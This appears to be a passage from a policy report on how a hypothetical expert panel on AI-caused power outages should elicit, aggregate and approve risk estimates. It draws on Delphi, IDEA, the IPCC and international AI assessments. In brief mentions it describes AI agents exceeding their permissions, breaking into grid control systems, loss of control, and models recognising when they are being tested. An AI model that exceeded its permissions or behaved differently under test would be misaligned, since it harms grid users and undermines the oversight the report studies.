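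Medians also hide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the outage panel published only its median, readers could not tell whether its experts disagreed with each other or were individually uncertain.

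### Three procedures for questioning experts

The simplest way to get a number from ten experts is to have them talk until they agree, but the first person to speak tends to influence everyone else, and junior members may not want to contradict a famous colleague. Researchers call structured alternatives to open discussion "expert elicitation".

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts anonymous to each other. A facilitator sends each expert the question, and they reply privately with an estimate and their reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts can revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the facilitator reports the final spread of estimates, usually with the median.

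Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds, because they don't have to admit a mistake in public. But an expert who sees that she is far from the median may move towards it to avoid standing out. If the spread of answers narrows, the facilitator can't be sure whether the experts learned something or conformed.

Noetel (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of AI risks with 272 experts, carried out in late 2025. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses.

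These answers are much more pessimistic than the Forecasting Research Institute's. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The risks clearly overlap, and some of them, such as inequality and unemployment, do gradual damage that wouldn't count as a single event. Even so, it is hard to believe that the two groups of experts agree about the level of risk. Before using a number from a survey, a legislature should check who answered it and what they were counting.

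The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and it works like this:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes people think about how they could be wrong before they commit to a number.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. The experts then discuss why they differ, share evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way. Nobody tries to reach a consensus.
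3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The facilitator combines them mathematically, usually with a simple average.

The discussion is especially useful for catching ambiguous questions. Half the outage panel might be counting attacks that a criminal ordered, and the other half only those that nobody asked for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows how easily even specialists can get this wrong. The institute had to correct its first report after readers noticed that one question measured how panellists expected each other to vote, not the probability of the event.

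Delphi and the basic version of IDEA give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts first answer perhaps ten or twenty questions whose answers the facilitator knows but they don't. For each question, they give a low value that they think has a 5 per cent chance of being above the true answer, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 95 per cent chance of being above it.

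Each expert then gets two scores. The calibration score depends on how often the truth falls where she said it would. With 20 questions, about two true answers should lie outside her range. If eight do, she is badly overconfident. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can avoid surprises by saying that a blackout will last between one minute and one year. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get her weight, and experts with very poor calibration can receive a weight of zero.

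On the Caribbean island of Montserrat in the 1990s, volcanologists weighted experts by their test results when officials needed to know whether people could safely stay in their homes. In most studies that compare the two, this method has done better than weighting experts equally. It could also make the result easier for political parties to accept, because a party whose favourite expert gets little weight can see which questions she got wrong.

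### Why test questions are hard to write

The test only helps if experts who do well on it also do well on the real question. For volcanoes, facilitators can ask about past eruptions. No AI agent has ever caused a blackout on its own initiative, so they cannot ask how long past blackouts of that kind lasted.

Facilitators could ask about other rare events, but they would need a very large number of them. Suppose the test covers 20 possible incidents and none happens. The probability of that result was 82 per cent (0.99²⁰) if each incident had a 1 per cent chance, and 36 per cent if each had a 5 per cent chance. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the optimists or the pessimists were better calibrated, and the outage panel's members disagree over probabilities like these.

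Questions about near-term progress in AI are easier to score but go out of date quickly. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that opened on 20 April, three groups of forecasters predicted how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. Each group's median was between three and four hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Later respondents could therefore have looked up this result before answering.

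Knowing how fast AI improves may not help much with blackouts either. The institute leaves open how much to trust people's views about 2100 if they turn out to be right about AI in 2030. Jackson and colleagues also say that well-calibrated estimates from specialists are persistently hard to get when modelling AI risk.

The outage panel could write some decent test questions from its own evidence. Its testers could run agents against the replica network and keep the results sealed until every member had predicted them. Grid operators could supply unpublished restoration times from drills. The answers would show which members understand break-ins and which understand recovery, but not who can predict how many agents will try to enter a control system in four years. The panel should therefore weight members' judgements by test scores for the steps it can test and equally for the rest.

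### Why an average can mislead

Suppose the panel follows the IDEA protocol, and after the second round five members say 0.1 per cent and five say 20 per cent. The ordinary mean is (5 × 0.1 + 5 × 20) ÷ 10, or 10.05 per cent.

Many forecasters would average the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

- For 0.1 per cent, the odds are 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001.
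- For 20 per cent, they are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten odds. With two equal groups, this equals √(0.001 × 0.25), or about 0.0158. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.0158 ÷ 1.0158, or about 1.6 per cent.

| How the panel combines the estimates | Result | Likelihood score on the British scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.05% | 4 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 3 |
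| Mean, if the low group says 0.01% instead | 10.0% | 4 |
| Geometric mean of the odds, if the low group says 0.01% instead | 0.5% | 2 |

The members' judgements are the same in the first two rows, but the outage falls in a different likelihood band in each. A party that wanted a low score could get one by choosing the formula.

If the legislature thinks one group is right but has no idea which, the mean is the correct answer, because the risk is then equally likely to be 20 per cent or almost nothing. The geometric mean makes more sense if every member is making a noisy guess at the same quantity, and it often performs well on ordinary forecasting questions. Its weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that the result falls by about two-thirds if the low group changes its estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and nobody on the panel could defend such a precise distinction.

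The median doesn't solve the problem. It is also 10.05 per cent here, and it would fall to 0.1 per cent if one member moved from the high group to the low one.

No member believes either average, 10.05 per cent or 1.6 per cent, so the panel should report the two groups separately. It should give the number of members in each, their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds. If the legislature needs an average for a form, the panel can add one, as long as it chose the formula before anyone gave an estimate and explains how it calculated the number.

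Legislators can still make a decision with two numbers. Suppose a blackout would cost £400 million and a £10 million programme would prevent it. Leaving deaths aside, the programme is worth the money if the risk is above 2.5 per cent. The mean is above that threshold, but the geometric mean is below it. A legislator can instead estimate how likely the worried group is to be right. If she puts that chance above about 12 per cent, the expected risk exceeds 2.5 per cent and the programme is worth funding, even if she is fairly sceptical of the group.

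The panel can also look for the source of the split by collecting estimates for each step separately. Suppose all ten members accept that 5 per cent of serious break-in attempts succeed and that 5 per cent of successful break-ins cause the full blackout. The group at 20 per cent must then expect about 18 such attempts a year, and the group at 0.1 per cent about one every 12 years. The panel can use incident logs to partly resolve this disagreement about how often attempts occur.

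Narrower questions may also be easier for rivals to accept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would tell governments when they could safely relax a limit on AI development. Governments might reject the council's overall probability of catastrophe because they care about different harms or are more cautious than the experts. Finke suggests that the council instead judge progress on specific problems the governments have already agreed are important. The outage panel must answer the overall question because the legislature asked it, but the parties may trust the answer more if they can see each part of it.

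### Probability, confidence and the Iraq estimate

The two groups on the panel might also have very different grounds for their numbers. American intelligence agencies deal with this by stating separately how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgement. An analyst could give a 50 per cent chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but with high confidence for the fair coin and low confidence for the bent one. The agencies' rules forbid combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence, because readers mix them up.

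*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends something similar for AI. Policymakers would ask experts how strong the evidence for an outcome is, and then how strong the evidence against it is. Suppose a member thinks the evidence supports at least a 5 per cent chance of a blackout and at least a 70 per cent chance of no blackout. The risk could then be anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent. The 25-point gap reflects what she doesn't know, which a single estimate would not show. Her colleague who says 0.1 per cent would also have to show whether he has strong evidence of safety or has just seen no evidence of danger.

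Agencies can also print dissents in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons is the most famous example. Most agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, saying the evidence didn't make a compelling case. The Energy Department, whose staff knew the most about uranium centrifuges, accepted the majority's conclusion but doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for centrifuges.

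After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme. The State Department's dissent was right, and anyone with access to the estimate could have read it, but it had little effect for several reasons. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks, and Congress voted to authorise the war some ten days later. Few members seem to have read the full classified text. The public version left out the dissent and mentioned doubts about the tubes without revealing that they came from the government's own centrifuge experts. The Bush administration had also been arguing for war for months, and a more prominent dissent probably would not have prevented the war.

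Confidence levels didn't help either, since the estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. The dissenters got some things wrong. The State Department's bureau accepted the claims about chemical and biological weapons, which also turned out to be false.

To avoid at least some of these failures, the outage panel should print any dissent directly beneath the finding it disputes, in both the summary and the main text, and keep it in every public version. It should also say what the dissenter knows about the subject, so that a legislator will notice if the only member who thinks a blackout would be short is the one who used to run a control room.

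### What opponents have written together

People who disagree about AI have occasionally tried to write down what they agree on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) does this for two well-known camps. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and rapidly become superhuman. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two groups together and wrote the paper's first draft after talking to them.

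Some of them had attended a workshop in July 2025 that looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, didn't find any. They eventually listed 11 points of agreement, which the magazine Asterisk published that November. The most useful one for the outage panel is that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems. They also wanted independent auditors to test models during and after training.

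The two camps did not compromise on the main question, and Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground is hard to find. Instead, each camp said when its own view would stop applying. The *AI 2027* camp accepted that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning it can do virtually everything that top human workers can. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their framework will have failed if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

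The second statement, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), warns that AI systems might soon do so much AI research that they compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment, so the paper doesn't commit those three companies to anything.

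| Authors | What they accepted | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen) | AI spreads gradually until strong AGI. The world will probably look much the same in early 2029. | Whether automated research leads to a sudden jump in ability, and whether any safeguard would work if AI systems didn't share human goals. |
| "Normal technology" (Kapoor, Narayanan) | AI may soon match experts on most existing tests. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. | How much those tests reveal about real jobs, and whether slow adoption and a lack of real-world data will limit progress. |
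| Company scientists in the 2026 paper | Governments should place monitors inside AI companies, require reports on automation and be able to halt unsafe research. | Whether their employers agree. |
| Academic scientists in the 2026 paper | Faster AI research could bring great benefits. Limited hardware and diminishing returns might prevent an explosion. | Whether an explosion will happen, and how fast it would be. |

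The 2026 paper is impressive because some of its authors asked for controls on their own companies. It is weaker evidence of agreement between optimists and pessimists, since they seem to have been worried already. But other researchers are worried too. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that many expect AI to change the world more than any previous technological revolution, because it will automate AI research. A sceptic could still fairly say that a warning about unstoppable AI also advertises how powerful the companies' products are.

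Agreement doesn't make a forecast correct, either. In 2025, both camps expected that AI wouldn't operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Less than a year later, by August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, according to the paper on an intelligence explosion. The figure is Anthropic's own, but it is in tension with the shared forecast.

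### Does agreement weaken the findings?

The usual objection to consensus is that people reach it by settling on the weakest statement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) illustrates the problem. It summarises a meeting at the US Capitol of about 80 people from government, industry and research, whose estimates of when human-level AI might arrive varied widely. They broadly agreed that advanced AI "could pose significant" risks and that the government should take "no-regrets" steps, which would be useful however AI develops. Almost nobody could object to that, but it is too general to help a legislator decide, for example, how much to spend on substations.

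The joint text of 2025 shows that agreed wording can be demanding. Both camps supported a ban on letting AI systems control critical infrastructure, which would be inconvenient for many businesses. One camp fears systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the other thinks they will remain unreliable. However, none of their 11 points gave a probability of catastrophe. People with different views can often support the same precaution, but somebody has to give way for them to agree on a number.

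Headlines can also drop a paper's careful wording. The 2026 paper describes its evidence as "preliminary" and says what an intelligence explosion "could" do. 최 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*, reported it in a South Korean newspaper under a headline that means roughly "In an intelligence explosion, humanity perishes", though the article made clear that extinction was the extreme case. When an assessment avoids precise numbers to sound cautious, headline writers are free to supply their own version.

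Defenders of consensus are partly right to reply that a printed dissent removes the pressure to dilute. A member who thinks the risk is 20 per cent doesn't have to sign "cannot be ruled out", because she can publish her own figure. The majority may also keep a stronger sentence if it knows she will expose a weak one. But members who have worked together for months may not want to spoil the report by dissenting, and a chair who is proud of unanimity can make dissent feel disloyal. The majority can also soften its text to avoid a dissent. And people can ignore a printed dissent even when it is correct, as the Iraq estimate showed.

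A company could also misuse dissent by quoting one member out of ten for years as proof that experts are divided. The panel can limit this by requiring every dissenter to give a probability, name the evidence behind it and say what would change their mind. It should also publish how many members took each view, so that readers can tell a nine-to-one split from an even one.

The better protection against mild wording is to collect the numbers before anybody drafts a sentence. If all ten members give their final estimates privately, and the rules require the report to print every one of them, the drafters can't negotiate the figures away. They can argue about adjectives, but a reader will see whether the adjectives fit. In the example, all ten members could sign this finding without anyone giving way:

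> "Five members put the probability of a serious outage within five years at about 0.1 per cent, and five put it at about 20 per cent. Confidence in both figures is low. The members disagree mainly about how often AI agents will try to enter power networks' control systems. Two more years of complete incident logs would probably show which group is closer to the truth."

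## Approving the text

All ten members of the outage panel could sign that finding, but their report will contain hundreds of other sentences, and companies, ministers and party leaders will want to change some of them. A minister who can't change the 20 per cent figure might still persuade the drafters to put it in an appendix. Whoever approves the final text therefore has a lot of influence over what legislators learn.

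Three international assessments differ in who approves the text. Governments approve the summaries of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A chair makes the final decisions on the text of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the 40 members of the United Nations' new AI panel decide on their own text.

### How governments approve a climate report

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988 to review published research on climate change. Its members are governments, and its authors are scientists who work without pay. A full cycle of reports takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Each report goes through these steps:

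1. Experts draft an outline, and governments approve it. This is called "scoping".
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments have elected, chooses among the nominees.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it.
4. The authors send a second draft, with a first version of the summary, to both experts and governments. They have to answer every comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they have done so. For the 2021 report on climate science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.
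5. Governments comment on the final draft of the summary, then meet the authors for about a week to approve it line by line.

At that meeting, delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence on a screen. Each sentence needs consensus, so one determined government can hold it up. The authors are in the room and can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters. The chapters can run to thousands of pages, and governments "accept" them as a whole without editing them. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' answers, so outsiders can see who had asked for what before the final meeting.

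### Words with fixed meanings

Delegates who mean different things by "likely" could keep arguing about whether a danger is likely, so the IPCC gives its authors a fixed scale for such terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
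| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors also rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how much the experts agree. Unless the authors state otherwise, a likelihood term implies at least high confidence.

The scale lets readers follow a judgement from one report to the next. In 2001, the IPCC thought it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It called human influence "very likely" the main cause in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013.

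But the scale would work badly for the outage panel, because the ranges overlap. Five members put the risk at 0.1 per cent and five at 20 per cent, and both figures count as "unlikely". All ten could agree on the word, and the legislature would not learn that one group thought the risk 200 times greater than the other. Readers also tend to misjudge the words. In a study across 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people understood the IPCC's terms better when the numbers appeared next to them.

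### What governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on limiting emissions. The draft included figures showing how emissions had changed in four groups of countries, sorted by income. Much of the recent growth came from upper-middle-income countries, which included China.

Several developing countries objected to figures that grouped countries by income. Governments were preparing to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement, and the 1992 climate treaty put the heaviest duties on a fixed list of developed countries. Grouping countries by income suggested a different way to divide those duties. The delegates couldn't agree, so they removed the figures and the related text from the summary. The material stayed in the chapters and in a longer technical summary, which far fewer politicians read.

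Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had also cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject. He said they would approve the section only if the authors took out everything that made any government uncomfortable.

The same could easily happen to an outage report. Suppose the panel's draft has a table showing how often each developer's agents exceeded their permissions. A party that receives donations from one of those developers might accept every sentence about agents in general and object only to the table, arguing that the companies counted incidents differently. That objection might be correct, just as income is only one of several reasonable ways to group countries. But if the table were cut, the legislature would lose the comparison it most needed to know whom to regulate.

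### Does approval dilute the findings or bind governments to them?

The Berlin meeting was probably not typical. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions and found that the text generally grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval. It shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and governments failed to agree. Oil-exporting countries also approved the increasingly firm statements about human influence. On this evidence, line-by-line approval does little damage to well-supported scientific findings, but it can remove facts that would affect who has to pay.

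Defenders of approval argue that it commits governments to the findings. A minister whose delegation agreed to a sentence can't easily call it propaganda the following year. Delegates who have spent a week questioning the authors also understand the report better than if they had only read it.

The commitment can be weak, however. In October 2018, the United States joined in approving the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, but said that its approval was not an endorsement of the findings. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. A government's approval therefore does little to bind a successor that disagrees, or even the same government when the findings become inconvenient.

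For a cross-party assessment, line-by-line approval would require both parties to accept each sentence. If they did, neither could disown the report after an election, which would be a bigger benefit than the IPCC gets from any single government's approval. But each party would also have a veto. One might reject a probability of 20 per cent and the other 0.1 per cent, and they could settle on "unlikely" a day before the deadline. Oweke reports that IPCC approvals have become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and rival parties arguing about AI would face that difficulty from the start.

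### A chair has the last word

The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments much less power. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs it, has "ultimate responsibility" for the text. For the 2026 edition, he led more than 30 writers, including two lead writers and the leaders of individual chapters. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations.

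The secretariat, which organises the work, is split between the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British government owns the copyright, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

The nominees on the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel doesn't endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach, and that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or of the governments that supported it. China nominated a panel member, for instance, but that doesn't mean it accepts the report's conclusions about loss of control. Governments give up very little by taking part, which helps explain why so many do, and they can also ignore the report's conclusions without contradicting themselves.

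Disagreement appears mainly in the text itself. The interim edition of May 2024 also printed an objection from Ireland's nominee, who largely agreed with the content but worried that the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. The 2025 edition described how expert opinion on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely. The 2026 edition covers individual disagreements with a general disclaimer, which is convenient for the writers but doesn't show readers how many contributors objected to a particular sentence.

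The choice of contributors helps protect against one-sidedness. Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology, was one of the writers, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Geoffrey Hinton, who is far more worried. But Bengio, as chair, has the final say, and he has publicly warned about an intelligence explosion. A sceptical legislator could fairly ask whether a chair with the opposite opinion would have approved the same summary. The outage panel has two co-chairs partly for this reason.

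The big advantage of a chair is speed. The report comes out every year, and the writers published two shorter "key updates" between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities, and the second, a month later, covered safeguards and risk management. If governments had needed to approve each sentence of those updates, AI companies might have released another generation of models before the delegates finished.

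The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. Bengio told Time magazine that American officials had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The writers published on schedule anyway. Under the IPCC's rules, American objections could have held up the summary for days, and the other governments might have accepted weaker wording to reach consensus. But the writers' independence also gave the Trump administration no reason to defend the findings, and it has not defended them.

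### Forty members decide for themselves

The UN panel's members are individual scientists and other experts, and no government approves their text. In 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set up an advisory body on AI. That body recommended an international scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025.

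More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. In *Press Conference by Secretary-General António Guterres at United Nations Headquarters*, Guterres presented a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists are among the members, but all 40 serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

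The panel's independence from governments was contentious from the start. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. They agreed on a vague resolution that didn't specify how the panel should make its rules. Governments set the IPCC's rules, including what counts as a conflict of interest, but the AI panel's members had to work out their own procedures while writing their first report.

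The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about three months to produce its preliminary report (2026), which came out on 1 July after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The members describe the report as "a broad consensus" and state that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the panel would include only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

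Ressa's rule is cautious, but oddly it can exclude the findings policymakers may most need to hear about. It would include a finding if experts broadly agreed that a risk was small, but not if half of them thought it was small and half thought it was large. The outage panel's split estimate would be left out.

### Criticism of the UN panel and its answers

A week after the launch, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, and 40 experts from different disciplines must have disagreed about something. The critics wanted the panel to explain how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.

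This seems mostly right. The panel lists subjects on which it can't draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much AI helps people make biological weapons. It also explains that economists' productivity forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions. But those passages describe gaps and disputes in the research, and don't show where the panel's own members disagreed.

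Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was founded with a technology fortune) but not the amounts or conditions. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The critics stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they would like the public to be able to check. The European Medicines Agency, for example, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them confidentially. Dignum, one of the critics, had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and disclosed this in the article.

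Even a definition can start a dispute. The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the report obscures who is responsible for AI, although he finds a sensible line deep in the text that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. An outage report that says "the agent cut off the power" could draw the same objection, because it leaves out whoever gave the agent access to the network.

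In September, the UN panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), stated that the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings and that the secretariat doesn't direct the science. This answers the critics' question about whether governments or officials could filter the text, but it doesn't address dissent or members' interests. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict doesn't show that anybody changed a finding, but the panel had just assessed an incident at OpenAI and would have been in a much better position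 if it had published its members' declarations of interest first.

The brief also shows what independent members can do quickly, since an unedited version came out about ten weeks after the attack. The panel separated what had happened from what might happen later, and it neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring. But the press release also contains the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much easier to put in a headline. An assessment's press release needs the same approval as its findings because many more people will read it.

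The two AI assessments involve some of the same people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. If both assessments reach the same conclusion, a legislator shouldn't count that as two fully independent opinions.

### Agreement on what to study

Rivals find it much easier to agree on which questions need research. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting of AI scientists that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes also took part, though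 no one from the US government is listed as a contributor. All contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

They agreed on four broad areas of research: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, keeping control of systems in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. The priorities within these areas are fairly specific. For example, researchers should develop tests that still work when a model recognises it is being tested, and find ways to check the work of AI systems that supervise other AI systems, both of which would help the outage panel.

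Casper and Mindermann explain that a shared research agenda "serves every party at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. A company can support better tests without delaying a product or admitting that its agents are dangerous. Two experts can also want the same study while expecting opposite results. On the outage panel, the member who estimates 0.1 per cent may want two more years of incident logs because he expects them to show that break-in attempts are rare, while his colleague who estimates 20 per cent may want them because she expects them to show that attempts are common.

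People can also agree on a research agenda without giving anything up. If someone insists on another topic, the writers can add it, but they can't put a single probability at both 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent. Dividing a fixed budget among the topics would be a harder test, because more money for one would mean less for another.

Agreement on what to study is still useful when the outage panel is divided on its estimate. The panel could print, next to its estimate, a joint list of the studies most likely to narrow the range. It should make clear that supporting a study of AI agents in control rooms doesn't mean expecting a blackout. Otherwise, campaigners could claim that all ten people who signed the list support the higher number.

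### A rule for the outage report

The legislature can give politicians a say without letting them edit the findings. In the IPCC's process, governments do the least harm to the science when they approve the outline, because nobody knows the answers yet. The outage panel's board should likewise choose the question the panel will answer, the definition of a serious outage and the headings of the report before the panel starts work. After that, only panel members should decide the findings.

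The timetable leaves four weeks for review and printing. On the first day, the staff director would send the same draft to the companies, power network operators, ministries, outside reviewers and the board's 12 politicians. Each would have ten working days to reply. In the third week, the board would spend a day questioning the panel, much as delegates question IPCC authors. Board members could ask the panel to clarify sentences, but the panel would decide on any changes. The last week would be for printing.

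| Change | Who can ask for it | Who decides | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fact | Anyone who received the draft | The staff director, or the panel if the correction affects a finding | The old and new wording, who asked, and the evidence |
| Delaying or removing a passage for security | A company, network operator or government agency | The panel, or the jointly chosen referee if they disagree | Where the gap is, the type of reason, and when any delay ends |
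| Changing a finding | A panel member | Seven of the ten members | Both versions, the vote, the reason and any dissent |
| Changing a probability | The member who gave it | The same member | Both numbers and the reason |
| Changing the summary or press release | A panel member or the staff director | Seven of the ten members | The final wording, with the finding that supports each claim |

The line between correcting a fact and changing a finding will cause the most arguments. A request should count as a correction only if it comes with evidence that a critic of the company could check. Suppose the draft states that an agent exceeded its permissions in 12 of 400 test runs, and the developer shows from the logs that the testers set up two of those 12 runs wrongly. The panel should exclude both runs and print 10 of 398. If the developer instead wants to call the other breaches "minor", that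 is a judgement, which it can put in a signed response at the back.

If a correction affects the evidence behind the estimates, every member should get two days to revise theirs privately. Most changes would probably be small. A large change might be reasonable, but readers should be able to see that it followed a company's comments.

Ninety days should be enough to fix most faults, so a security delay should end then unless the referee hears a new reason to extend it.

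A minister could try to get around these rules by phoning a panel member, so members should report any outside contact about a finding during the four weeks, and the public record should list it. This wouldn't stop a determined minister, but a member who changed a number the day after such a call would have to explain why.

Once all these changes are published, partisans will search the record for embarrassing early wording, and members may write more cautiously if they know everyone will see their first version. The panel can limit both problems by keeping its discussions private, as the National Academies do, and recording only changes made after the draft has gone out for review. It should also release the record on the same day as the report. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, would have the UN panel's working groups publish preliminary drafts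 as soon as they approve them. That would make later changes even easier to spot, and it could suit a permanent body that publishes several reports a year. But for a single report on a disputed question, it would give lobbyists four weeks to act on the draft before the final version came out.

Under these rules, a party leader who wanted to remove the 20 per cent figure would have to persuade the five members who gave it, and the report would show their old number beside the new one.

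## Winning acceptance and keeping it

A party leader who can't remove the 20 per cent figure from the report can still tell her members to ignore it. On publication day, most legislators will decide whether to believe the outage panel without reading much of its report. Researchers have run good experiments on how people make such decisions, although mostly with ordinary citizens and on subjects like climate change and vaccines.

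### Who counts as an expert

For *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and two colleagues showed about 1,500 American adults the profile of an invented scientist. He had a doctorate from one leading university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read a passage in which he called climate change a proven danger, and others read one in which he said it was too early to tell. The researchers then asked participants whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

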